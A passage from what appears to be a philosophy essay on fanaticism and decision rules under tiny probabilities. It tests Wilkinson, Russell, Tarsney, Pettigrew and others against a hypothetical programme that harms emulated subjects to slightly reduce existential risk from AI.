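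Wilkinson puts more weight on the consequences of rejecting fanaticism. He adapts the Egyptology objection, which philosophers first used against the view that we should maximise average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends on whether the child's life would raise the average over everyone who ever lives. Prospective parents would therefore need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems ridiculous.

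A similar problem arises for gambles. The following example is based on one in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay in an online introduction to utilitarianism. Suppose you can create one happy life for certain or take a 1% chance of creating 101, and you prefer the certain life. The population of a distant planet, which you cannot affect, depends on the same chance event. If your gamble would pay off, nobody will live there. Otherwise, the planet will have between 1 and 100 happy people, and each number has an overall probability of 0.99%. The table adds the lives there to the lives you create.

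| Total happy lives | Chance if you take the certain life | Chance if you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The gamble moves a hundredth of a percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best, so it is better by stochastic dominance. This principle holds that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Few decision theorists reject it. So people who prefer the certain life must either ignore the principle or change their minds because of strangers on a planet they cannot affect. The example also works with a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives and a planet of up to a million people.

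In this example the two lotteries depend on the same event, but Wilkinson shows that they need not. Suppose you reject fanaticism, so that in some case you do not think the risky option is better than the safe one. You are also unsure how good life was in ancient Egypt. If you give enough probability to extremely good and extremely bad values, the risky option combined with the value of ancient Egypt stochastically dominates the safe option combined with that value. Your choice then depends on how unsure you are about Egyptian history, although that history is the same whichever option you choose. Wilkinson concedes that people may know enough about Egypt for this particular case not to arise.

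His Indology objection concerns the Indus Valley civilisation (3300 to 1300 BCE), about which archaeologists know less. Suppose you are unsure how much good those lives contained, but years of research would settle the question. Whatever the answer, it would add the same fixed amount to the value of both options, and you would go back to not preferring the risky one. You know this now, but you still have to call the risky option better until you have done the research.

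Our uncertainty about how much life the universe contains could affect whether the programme is better than sparing the emulated subjects. For one family of probability distributions with the right shape, Wilkinson requires the spread to be at least as large as the certain good divided by the gamble's probability of success. For the worked programme, that is about 3.3 × 10¹⁵ life-years, the size of future at which its expected gain equals the harm. He also cites an argument that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has a suitable shape for probabilities of one in a billion or more, and probably for much lower ones. If so, people who reject fanaticism but accept stochastic dominance may still have to say that the programme is better, provided the future it might secure is large enough.

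### Russell's reply

Russell argues that fanatics face the same kind of inconsistency. In one lottery, a fair coin is flipped until it lands heads, and if that takes *n* flips, 2ⁿ happy lives are created. There is a half chance of 2 lives, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected lives must therefore rank the lottery above every result it could have. Russell shows that fanaticism implies that some lotteries are better than each of their possible results, even without expected value theory.

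Now suppose two such lotteries use different coins, and the second always produces one extra life. The second is clearly better. But if you learn that the second has produced 1,025 lives, the first, still unplayed, is better, and the same would be true for any other number. Fanatics must therefore prefer the second lottery while knowing that they would stop preferring it whatever they learned about its result. The Indology objection was supposed to be a problem for people who reject fanaticism, but it relies on the principle that if, whatever you learned, one option would not be better, then it is not better now. Given stochastic dominance, fanaticism violates that principle, so the premises of Wilkinson's argument contradict each other.

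The example with the distant planet has a related weakness. It assumes that what happens far away, unaffected by us, is irrelevant to which option is better. Russell tests this assumption with two slightly worse versions of the coin lottery, which add a second coin. If the second coin lands heads, the first version pays 1 life and the second pays one less than twice the original prize. If it lands tails, they swap. Each version then has a half chance of 1 life, a quarter chance of 3 and an eighth chance of 7, and so on, so each is worse than the original. Suppose we run one of them here and the other in a distant galaxy. If the original coin first lands heads on the third flip, they pay 1 and 15, the same total as two copies of the original lottery paying 8 each. The totals always match. Replacing the original with a worse lottery in both places therefore makes nothing worse overall, so the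 assumption cannot be right in general if stochastic dominance is.

One might answer that the trouble comes from lotteries with infinitely many possible results, and restrict the assumption to finite ones. The argument for fanaticism would still go through, because the table above needs only the restricted assumption. But Russell sees no obvious reason to believe the restricted assumption that doesn't also support the unrestricted one. Wilkinson cannot easily dismiss infinite lotteries either, because his uncertainty about the Indus Valley has infinitely many possible values. Russell thinks every consistent view is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them, so he does not conclude that fanaticism is false. A company that used fanaticism to justify harming its subjects would therefore be relying on a premise that specialists have not settled.

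### Small changes to a risk that is not small

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that work on existential risk is rarely a choice between a certainty and a long shot. Without a particular programme, humanity still has some middling chance of surviving, and the programme raises that chance slightly. Voting is similar, because your candidate already has a reasonable chance of winning and your vote raises it very slightly.

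Many experts do not think the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. These surveys are several years old, and the answers vary widely. But even 0.38% is more than a thousand times the effect of the worked programme, which would cut the risk by three in a million, or from 5% to 4.9997% if the risk is 5%.

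Russell describes a sacrifice for a minute cut in existential risk as almost certain to do no good. Tarsney thinks this description focuses on the difference we make, when we should care about how well things turn out. On his description, none of the possible outcomes need be improbable, and the sacrifice changes their probabilities only slightly.

People who dislike fanaticism will probably dislike the programme under either description. To reject it in general, they need a stronger principle than a ban on long shots. They need to hold that some certain benefit is better than any sufficiently small shift in probability from a bad outcome to a good one, whatever the starting probabilities. Tarsney proves that this principle makes preferences circular. The table shows his proof with three equally likely possibilities. Its numbers count improvements to the world, such as an extra year of someone's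 life.

| | Possibility A | Possibility B | Possibility C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one step | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two steps | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three steps | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step adds one improvement in every possibility and removes four from one of them. Someone who always chose the certain improvement over a one-third shift in probability would take every step and end up with three improvements for certain instead of four. Nobody ignores a probability of a third, but the proof also works with a million possibilities and a million steps, each of which shifts only a millionth of the probability. Tarsney assumes only that any outcome could be better, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that rational preferences are not circular.

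Something similar could happen to a regulator who refuses every harmful programme that cuts existential risk by three in a million or less. If the effects of such programmes simply added up, which they would not in reality, about 333,000 refusals could make the difference between certain survival and certain extinction. If the regulator thinks humanity's survival is worth 333,000 ordeals like Emma's, the refusals look wrong as a whole even though each one looks right on its own. A regulator who thinks survival would not justify the total harm avoids this problem, but does so by relying on a judgement about the harm rather than on how small the probabilities are.

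Tarsney recommends an intermediate view rather than fanaticism. On this view, you may have no preference between a fanatical gamble and the safe alternative, without regarding them as equally good. You may then choose the safe option repeatedly, as long as you treat each choice as a commitment and stop before your commitments lead to a certain loss. A person who ignored only differences smaller than one in 10¹⁵ would need at least 10¹⁵ steps to reach that loss. The company may therefore refuse to run the programme without being irrational, but the view does not require it to refuse. Tarsney admits that the only reason he gives for preferring his view to fanaticism is that fanaticism is counterintuitive.

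### Pascal's mugger and the moonshot

Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) is a story meant to show that maximising expected value leads to absurd choices. A mugger asks his victim how likely the mugger is to keep a promise, then promises a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet worthwhile in expectation. The lower the victim's estimate, the more he promises. Defenders of harm to emulated subjects use the same tactic when they claim a larger future benefit each time a critic lowers the estimate of the programme's chance of success.

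In the draft paper *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek tries to distinguish such offers from reasonable long shots. In his version of the mugging, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In his other case, Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children. She will release it in return for your pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek would refuse the mugger and pay the warlord, even if both offers had the same expected value.

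Kaczmarek's explanation is that snow in Los Angeles is improbable but ordinary, whereas the spell would force us to abandon our understanding of how the world works. He first proposes that we may ignore possibilities that are too different from the world as we understand it. This is too permissive, since we are often unsure which understanding is correct. Suppose you have built a device that will destroy the world if one theory of physics is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true, and you think each theory has a 50% chance of being true. The fact that the disaster would be bizarre according to the rival theory wouldn't justify switching the device on. Kaczmarek therefore says that a possibility is outlandish only if it requires theories that we scarcely believe and that together get a tiny share of our confidence. He thinks we may ignore outlandish possibilities, but he doesn't insist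 that we must.

By this test, the worked programme's chance of success is more like the snow than the spell. The 2026 memo's estimate depends on events, such as a worldwide halt to AI development, that are far from certain but would not overturn our understanding of the world. The size of the good is harder to judge. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would be an unusually good result, but it requires no exotic technology. Bostrom's 10⁵⁴ life-years require a civilisation to turn much of the reachable universe into computers running conscious minds. Known physics doesn't clearly forbid that, but a sceptic might think it so unlikely that it counts as outlandish.

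The sceptic should doubt that anyone will ever fill the universe with such minds, not that emulations can be conscious, because doubting their consciousness would also discount Emma's suffering. Kaczmarek's proposal does not address ordinary dishonesty. The warlord may throw the medicine into the sea whatever the weather, and a company may claim safety benefits that it does not intend to deliver.

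### When the prize is infinite

Wilkinson calls his main example Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You have $2,000 to give to charity. You can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made from positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, these computers might run infinitely many blissful lives. Any probability above zero times an infinite value is infinite, so the research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

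A finite harm to the subjects can outweigh a finite prize if the probability of the prize is low enough, but it cannot outweigh any chance of an infinite one, so ten billion years of torment become as negligible as a moment's discomfort. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories in general, including those that do not use expected value, rank any chance of an infinite good above any certain finite good. They call such theories "infinity-obsessed".

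The infinite version is a poor defence of the programme, however. If sparing the subjects also leaves some chance of an infinite future, then sparing them has infinite expected value too, and so does tossing a coin to decide whether to harm them. The company could instead rank its options by how likely each is to bring about the infinite good. But then a difference of one in 10¹⁰⁰ would outweigh any amount of suffering, and the company should drop the programme if a harmless project offered a chance even that much better.

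Another difficulty, which Bostrom raised in *Infinite Ethics*, is that if the universe already contains infinite amounts of good and bad, adding or removing a finite amount does not change the totals. Neither Emma's suffering nor the loss of a finite human future would then make a difference, so the company could not say that preventing extinction outweighs what it does to her.

### Which versions an anti-fanatic can block

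An anti-fanatic can fairly easily reject any version of the argument that needs an infinite prize, a promise that grows whenever its probability shrinks, or a mechanism that nobody has good reason to believe in. It is harder to reject a version that offers a tiny reduction in a substantial risk. A general rule against accepting a certain harm for such reductions leads to circular preferences, so Tarsney's view at most permits refusal.

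The worked programme isn't clearly fanatical, even if the future is modest. If a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, its expected gain is 300 times the harm. Three in a million is a small chance, but people take precautions against risks that small. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, it is about the average American's risk of dying in a car accident over eleven days, and most people wouldn't call it fanatical to wear a seat belt for that long.

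The memo's probability is tiny mainly because of doubts about whether the world will halt AI development and whether emulations will arrive in time, so under other circumstances it would not be small. If governments had already agreed to a halt, and finishing the programme would make emulations available before the halt collapsed, the memo's guess is that having them would cut existential risk by ten percentage points. Counting only people alive today, that is worth 3.2 × 10¹⁰ life-years, more than three times the harm to the subjects. The memo does not say that anyone would have to torment emulations to get this benefit. If that were necessary, rejecting fanaticism would not help the subjects. Their defenders would have to show that the estimates were wrong, or that the company may not torment them even when doing so would probably do more good than harm.

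## Decision rules that limit the pull of enormous stakes

The expected benefit of the programme in the worked example outweighs its 10¹⁰ life-years of harm whenever the future holds more than about 3.3 × 10¹⁵ life-years. But maximising expected life-years is only one way to choose under uncertainty. Under the standard theory, people should maximise expected *utility*. Utility is a number for how much an outcome counts in a choice, and it need not be proportional to life-years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and aversion to risk among four major challenges to this theory.

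Four alternative rules might change the result for the emulated subjects. To compare them, suppose that the chance of existential catastrophe is 5% without the programme and 4.9997% with it. The future contains either 10¹⁸ or 10⁵⁴ good life-years if humanity survives, and almost none after a catastrophe.

### A ceiling on value

People who accept bounded value think that more good lives always improve the world, but by less and less, so that its total value never passes a ceiling. One formula with this shape is

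*u*(*x*) = *C* × *x* / (*C* + *x*)

where *x* is the number of good life-years in the world and *C* is the ceiling. While *x* is far below *C*, *u* is almost equal to *x*. When *x* equals *C*, *u* is half the ceiling, and after that extra years add very little. The company multiplies *u*, not *x*, by the probabilities and adds up the results.

The programme raises the chance of survival by three in a million, so its expected gain is at most three millionths of the ceiling *C*. It therefore makes almost no difference whether the future holds 10¹⁸ life-years or 10⁵⁴, and Pascal's mugger cannot win by raising his offer. If the harm counts in full, the ceiling blocks the programme only if it is below the same 3.3 × 10¹⁵ life-years, which is equivalent to today's 8 billion people each living for about 400,000 years. The ceiling of 10¹⁵ considered earlier blocks the programme, but with a ceiling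 of 10¹⁷ the gain is nearly 30 times the harm. We could accept that value levels off and still not know which of these ceilings is right.

Counting the harm in full is also a problem, because the subjects' suffering lowers the total value of the world, and if that total levels off, the suffering should go into the formula too. Suppose the ceiling is 10¹⁵ and humanity survives for 10¹⁸ life-years. The world is then so close to the ceiling that taking away 10¹⁰ life-years lowers its value by only about 10,000. If the future holds 10⁵⁴ life-years, the loss is far smaller than the value of a single second of life. The harm keeps its full weight only if humanity dies out, because the world's total is then far below the ceiling. Extinction has a 5% chance, so the expected harm is about 5 × 10⁸, while the expected gain is still 3 × 10⁹. With the harm counted this way, a ceiling of 10¹⁵, which seemed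 to protect the subjects, favours the programme by six to one.

The ceiling blocks the programme only if it is below about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ life-years, or 21,000 years of today's population. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney gives an example of a ceiling this low, though he finds it implausible. On that view, any outcome at least as good as a trillion people living long, happy lives has the maximum utility. If a long life lasts a hundred years, the ceiling is 10¹⁴ life-years and the programme gains 3 × 10⁸, less than the expected harm of 5 × 10⁸. But on this view, the safer humanity already is, the less the subjects' torment counts. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.38%, the median superforecaster's figure for extinction by AI, the expected harm drops to 3.8 × 10⁷ and the company should go ahead.

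This follows from a general feature of bounded utility that Tarsney points out. If extinction is unlikely and the future will otherwise be very good, a sure benefit such as saving a life will probably go to a world whose utility is already near the upper bound, where it adds almost nothing. A tiny cut in the risk of extinction can then be worth more.

Someone who wants to protect the subjects could put a ceiling on happiness but not on suffering. Beckstead and Thomas's doubts about giving later years of suffering less weight support this. But then even rare suffering can make a large future worse than extinction, in which case the company should hope that its research fails. With a ceiling of 10¹⁵ on happiness and a future of 10¹⁸ life-years, the future is worse than extinction if more than one year in a thousand is as bad as a good year is good. With 10⁵⁴ life-years, the threshold falls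 to one year in 10³⁹.

A ceiling also has strange results in cases unrelated to extinction. Beckstead and Thomas describe two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails gives you an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives you 10⁸⁰ years and tails gives you an hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ years already bring you extremely close to the ceiling, then on this view you should choose the first gamble, giving up an even chance of 10⁷⁰ times as much happy life to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery. Neither gamble involves tiny probabilities, so the result can't be defended as a way to avoid fanaticism.

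They also describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. The utopians can choose an option that modestly benefits everyone alive if the official history is true, or one that benefits only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. With a ceiling, the second option may be better, because if the official history is true, the world is nearly as good as it can be and further benefits hardly count. People who adopt a ceiling to avoid chasing remote possibilities may therefore end up planning around the unlikely conspiracy theory.

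One could hold that every life is equally valuable but that *preferences* about risky options should level off as the number of lives at stake grows. Expected utility theory allows this, but Tarsney (2018) observes in *Exceeding Expectations* that its standard axioms allow almost any attitude to risk. They do not even require you to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. A company and its critics could each choose a ceiling that gives the answer they want, and both would satisfy the axioms.

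### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the value of the outcomes. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. In its simplest form, the rule is to maximise

the sum of *p* × *v* over all outcomes with *p* ≥ *t*

where *p* is an outcome's probability, *v* its value and *t* the threshold.

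This version breaks down because we can divide any outcome into smaller ones. "Humanity survives" covers countless possible histories, and each detailed history has a probability far below any sensible threshold. The company would therefore have to ignore survival if it listed the histories separately, but count it if it grouped them as one outcome. To avoid this problem, Beckstead and Thomas propose a better version, which they call tail discounting. We line up an option's possible results from worst to best, set aside the worst and best results up to a probability of *t* at each end, and compare the expected value of the rest, using the extremes only to break ties.

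Tail discounting doesn't protect the subjects. If *t* is 0.01%, the company ignores the worst and best 0.01% of results, but extinction has a probability of 5% and survival 95%, so most of each still counts. The programme still moves three millionths of the total probability from extinction to survival, and its expected gain is still 300 times the harm if the future holds 10¹⁸ life-years. Tarsney makes the same point about slightly reducing a 50% risk of extinction, where tail discounting is as fanatical as expected value.

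The rule can still help against the largest estimates. Bostrom supposed that a future of 10⁵⁴ life-years had a 1% chance of being possible, which is above the threshold. But a sceptic who gives it less than a 0.01% chance would set it aside along with the other best outcomes, and would then have to justify the programme by a smaller future. That is easy to do if a future of 10¹⁸ life-years is likely.

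To ignore the programme's small effect on the probabilities, the company needs a rule about differences. Tarsney describes one, quantile discounting, which also lines up each option's results from worst to best. Let *Q*(*q*) be the result at position *q*, so that *Q*(0.5) is the median. The rule is

prefer A to B if *Q* is higher for B over a range of at most *t*, and higher for A over a sufficiently large range

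Extinction takes up the lowest 5% of the range without the programme and the lowest 4.9997% with it. The programme therefore gives a better result over only three millionths of the range, and everywhere else it gives the same result with the subjects' ordeal added. If *t* is at least three in a million, the company should spare the subjects, whether the future holds 10¹⁸ life-years, 10⁵⁴ or infinitely many.

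The thresholds that philosophers use as examples fall on both sides of three in a million. Tarsney illustrates tail discounting with 0.01%, which is 33 times larger, and Beckstead and Thomas use one in 100,000, about three times larger. Tarsney also describes a person who ignores only differences smaller than one in 10¹⁵, and that person would have to count the programme's effect in full. A high threshold is hard to accept in everyday life, since an American who ignored probabilities up to 0.01% would have no safety reason to wear a seat belt for a year.

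Any exact threshold also creates a sudden jump. Beckstead and Thomas point out that with a threshold of one in 100,000, a 0.00001 probability of a good can count for nothing, while a 0.000011 probability of a large enough good outweighs any certain good. A tiny change in an estimate near the threshold can therefore reverse the decision, and the memo's three guesses about emulation are far too imprecise for a rule this sensitive.

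Small chances that we ignore one at a time can also add up, as the regulator's refusals did. If each release of a new AI system has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster and developers ignore that risk every time, the chance of at least one disaster after 100,000 releases is 63%.

Emulated subjects are vulnerable to this in two ways. First, the company could divide the harm. Suppose it runs a million tests, each with a one in 100,000 chance of causing an emulation 10,000 years of torment. With a threshold of 0.01%, every test counts as harmless, but the company should expect ten such ordeals, and the chance of avoiding all of them is about one in 22,000. Second, it could combine the benefits. If the effects of separate programmes add up, 34 programmes like the one in the worked example cut existential risk by just over 0.01%, which is above the threshold. Under this rule, the company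 should reject each programme on its own but, if it uses expected value above the threshold, accept all 34 together, with 34 times the suffering of one programme.

The obvious remedy, applying the threshold to a whole policy instead of a single act, requires someone to decide which acts belong to the policy. If it includes all research on AI safety, the combined effect on existential risk may be several percentage points, in which case the threshold excludes nothing.

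### Giving more weight to the worst results

Many people think it is reasonable to care about avoiding bad results more than maximizing expected value allows. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems rational.

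Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility accounts for Sheila's choice. For an option with only two possible results, the formula is

worst result + *R*(*q*) × (best result − worst result)

where *q* is the probability of the best result and *R* is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. It rises from 0 at *q* = 0 to 1 at *q* = 1. If *R*(*q*) = *q*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *R*(*q*) is *q* raised to a power above 1, the chance of the better result counts for less and the person is risk-averse. Sheila prefers the safe reserve if the power is more than about 1.03. Pettigrew also considers a power of 1.5, which he regards as moderate aversion. With that power, an even chance of seeing 100 species is worth about as much as 35 for certain.

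With more than two possible outcomes, the person starts with the value of the worst one and adds each further improvement, multiplied by *R*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least that much.

Risk aversion strengthens the case for the programme in the worked example. Sparing the subjects gives a 95% chance of the good future, and running the programme gives 95.0003%. With a power of 1.5, the difference between *R*(0.950003) and *R*(0.95) is about 4.4 in a million, up from three in a million under expected value. The harm happens whatever the result, so it still counts as 10¹⁰. The gain is therefore 440 times the harm for a future of 10¹⁸ life-years and 4.4 × 10³⁸ times for 10⁵⁴, compared with 300 and 3 × 10³⁸ under expected value. A cautious company wants the lower risk of extinction, but Emma is the one who suffers to provide it.

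The effect of risk aversion depends on how likely humanity already is to survive. If the chance of survival is less than about 44%, raising that chance to the power of 1.5 reduces the value of a small improvement, because doom remains probable and the improvement does little to rule it out. In most of the surveys that the argument relies on, the estimated chance of survival is much higher.

The answer also depends on what the company is averse to. If it applies the formula only to the difference that it makes, its best result has a probability of three in a million, and *R*(0.000003) is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. A future of 10¹⁸ life-years then counts for about 5 × 10⁹, which is half the harm, so the company should spare the subjects. But a future of 10⁵⁴ life-years still outweighs the harm. As Beckstead and Thomas show, risk weighting alone cannot prevent this, because *R*(*q*) is above zero whenever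 *q* is, so a large enough prize can make up for any small probability. Greaves and MacAskill's reasons for caring about the fate of the world instead of one's own effect on it also count against applying the formula only to the difference the company makes.

Pettigrew draws a more disturbing conclusion from risk aversion, because he allows that the long future could be terrible. In his model, one unit of value is a year of extraordinarily good life. Humanity has a one in 100 chance of early extinction, a one in 100,000 chance of a long, happy future worth 10¹⁹ units, and a one in ten million chance of an equally long, miserable future worth minus 10¹⁹. Otherwise the future is mediocre and worth 10¹¹. A donation that cuts the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 makes all the other futures proportionally more likely and raises expected value by about a billion units.

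With a power of 1.5, however, the miserable future's weight rises from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, while the happy future's falls from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The miserable future then has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely, so making both more probable does more harm than good. Pettigrew concludes that a moderately risk-averse person who accepts the longtermist's view of value should donate to a charity that brings about a painless end to humanity. He thinks many people will take this as proof that longtermists are wrong about value or about consequentialism, but he does not take a side.

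If that were right, the company should stop trying to prevent extinction, and the subjects would be safe. But the same reasoning recommends ending everybody's lives, so it is a poor way to protect the subjects. The conclusion also may not follow. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in The Monist, argues that even very risk-averse people might do better to reduce humanity's future dangers than to avoid them through extinction.

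That reply makes things worse for the emulated subjects. In Pettigrew's model, lowering the chance of the miserable future by one in a billion is worth 1.5 × 10¹⁰ units. If a year of Emma's ordeal counts as one unit of harm, that benefit outweighs all ten billion years of it. A company whose research made a permanent AI tyranny slightly less likely would have an even stronger argument under risk aversion than under expected value.

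It may matter whose attitude to risk the company uses. Pettigrew imagines the leader of eight roped climbers who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back, but the leader cannot consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Buchak suggests that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Pettigrew thinks this rule is too strict, and would only give cautious people extra weight.

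Applied to the emulations, this supports more caution about whether they are conscious. If there is a 1% chance that they are, and the company uses a power of 1.5 on their behalf, their possible suffering gets a weight of about 1.5% instead of 1%. That is a small correction compared with a factor of 300, let alone 10³⁸. The cautious attitudes of everyone who might die in a catastrophe also count, so a company that consults all affected people could still conclude that it should harm the emulations to protect those at risk.

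### Choosing only what nothing else dominates

Tarsney's earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations*, aims to explain why we should usually maximise expected value without being obliged to accept extreme long shots. It relies on stochastic dominance, the principle from Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism. Option A dominates option B if

Pr(A gives at least *x*) ≥ Pr(B gives at least *x*) for every *x*, and the probability is strictly greater for some *x*

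Most decision theorists treat avoiding dominated options as one requirement among several. Tarsney proposes that it is the only requirement, so you may choose any option that no alternative dominates.

Taken alone, the requirement is very weak, because it lets the company either run the programme or spare the subjects. The programme in the worked example does not dominate sparing the subjects, because it could lead to a world where humanity dies out and the subjects have suffered as well. Sparing them does not dominate the programme either, because the programme gives a slightly higher chance of a good future.

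As with Wilkinson's ancient Egyptians, the situation changes if the company cares about the total value in the world and is unsure how much there is already, which Tarsney calls background uncertainty. His example is a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. On its own, the gamble does not dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing cannot cause a death. But suppose you are also unsure how many good lives the rest of the universe contains. For any total *x*, the gamble can raise the world to at least *x* if the rest falls short by up to two lives, and can lower it below *x* if the rest exceeds *x* by less than one. If your uncertainty is spread widely enough, the first case is more likely than the second for every *x*, so the gamble dominates doing nothing. This holds if your probability density never changes by more than a factor of two within a span of three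 lives.

Tarsney proves that stochastic dominance matches the ranking by expected value more closely as background uncertainty widens, provided that the probabilities of extreme totals do not fall too quickly. He also proves that options whose advantage depends on tiny probabilities need far more uncertainty before they dominate. He presents this as a principled way to distinguish ordinary gambles from Pascal's mugging.

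We can work out where the subjects fall if the uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks in the middle and falls exponentially on both sides. When the future is very large, the programme needs roughly the spread that Wilkinson's condition requires, which is the harm divided by the change in probability.

- If it cut existential risk by ten percentage points, the spread would have to be around 10¹¹ life-years, or about twelve years of today's population.
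- At three in a million, the middle half of the distribution has to be at least 4.4 × 10¹⁵ life-years wide.
- At Bostrom's one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, it would have to be around 10³⁰ life-years wide.

The programme therefore lies between an ordinary choice and a Pascalian one. The required spread is 4.4 × 10¹⁵ life-years whether the future holds 10¹⁸ life-years or 10⁵⁴, so the company cannot make the programme compulsory by imagining a larger future. But that spread is only the total for a planet like ours with 8 billion people living on it for 550,000 years. Someone who takes seriously the possibility of inhabited planets elsewhere could easily be that uncertain, and the rule would then oblige the company to run the programme.

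Whether the programme dominates depends heavily on the shape of the uncertainty. With a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, the programme would never dominate, however wide the curve, because at low enough totals its slightly worse worst case always matters more than its chance of preventing extinction. Nobody can measure the probability of extreme totals of value in the universe precisely enough to know which shape is right, so the company's duty towards the people on its servers would depend on assumptions about life in other galaxies. Tarsney defends this kind of dependence, but Russell's objections to Wilkinson show that arguments combining dominance with background uncertainty have problems of their own.

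The rule can protect the subjects if their suffering exceeds the expected benefit, but expected value already favours sparing them in that case. For example, if only people alive today count, the programme gains about 10⁶ life-years and causes 10¹⁰ of harm, and sparing the subjects dominates given enough background uncertainty.

### The subjects under the four rules

The table uses a 5% chance of catastrophe. "Gain" is the programme's weighted gain divided by the weighted harm to the subjects.

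| Rule | Setting | Future of 10¹⁸ life-years | Future of 10⁵⁴ life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded value, harm counted in full | Ceiling of 10¹⁵ | Spare them (gain 0.3) | Spare them (gain 0.3) |
| Bounded value, harm under the same ceiling | Ceiling of 10¹⁵ | Run it (gain 6) | Run it (gain 6) |
| Small probabilities ignored, tail discounting | 0.01% | Run it (gain 300) | Run it (gain 3 × 10³⁸), unless so large a future is itself too improbable |
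| Small probabilities ignored, quantile discounting | 0.01% | Spare them | Spare them |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | Power of 1.5, applied to the fate of the world | Run it (gain 440) | Run it (gain 4.4 × 10³⁸) |
| Stochastic dominance, little background uncertainty | Laplace, middle half narrower than 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | Either is permissible | Either is permissible |
| Stochastic dominance, more background uncertainty | Laplace, middle half wider than 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | Run it | Run it |

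Quantile discounting gives the subjects the firmest protection in the table, but only because the programme reduces existential risk so little. If the same tests cut that risk by ten percentage points, the threshold would no longer apply, and the rule would permit the company to torment Emma. A low ceiling on value protects her only while the harm needed to secure survival is greater than the value of the capped future.

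None of the rules protects the subjects as such. If the subjects had understood the tests and volunteered for them, most people would think the moral situation was very different, but every entry in the table would stay the same. The formulas contain only amounts of value and their probabilities, so they leave out consent, innocence and the fact that the researchers themselves inflict the suffering.

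One could account for these things before applying any rule, by ranking every outcome in which the company torments an innocent person below every outcome in which it does not. The rules could still handle such a ranking in principle, since Tarsney's notion of choiceworthiness can cover any kind of moral reason. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a difficulty about killing that also arises here. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, it is unclear what to think of acts with a minuscule risk of doing so. An absolute bar that covered every such risk would forbid driving a car. The company may not know whether an emulation is conscious, so anyone defending the bar would also have to say what it forbids when the chance of consciousness is 1%.

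## Errors in the estimated benefit and the estimated harm

Every calculation so far depends on two estimates, a benefit of three in a million times the value of the future and a harm of 10¹⁰ life-years. Either could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### Three corrections to the benefit

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the total view and a broadly consequentialist outlook for the sake of argument, and objects only to how longtermists do the arithmetic.

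The first mistake is to quote cuts in *cumulative* risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over the whole future. We can influence the risk in our own century, and perhaps in the next few, but hardly the risk a million years from now. Bostrom valued a cut of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, at a hundred million lives, assuming that a billion people would live on Earth for a billion years. That is right only if the cut gives humanity an extra 10⁻⁸ chance of getting through all ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is

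(1 − *r*)ᴺ

and over ten million centuries this reaches 10⁻⁸ only if *r* is below about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, which makes no difference to his point.) The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk for the present century at one in six. The cut sounds tiny, but it requires a world almost 100,000 times safer than Ord thinks ours is.

The second mistake is to ignore *background risk*, the danger from everything that a programme does not address. Thorstad's example is a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that makes biological catastrophes 1% less likely. If ten billion people live on Earth for a million years, each life-year saved costs as little as 12.5 cents. Thorstad then supposes that the risk from all sources is 20% a century and that the programme lowers biological risk only in the present one. The lowest cost per life-year rises to $250,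 compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

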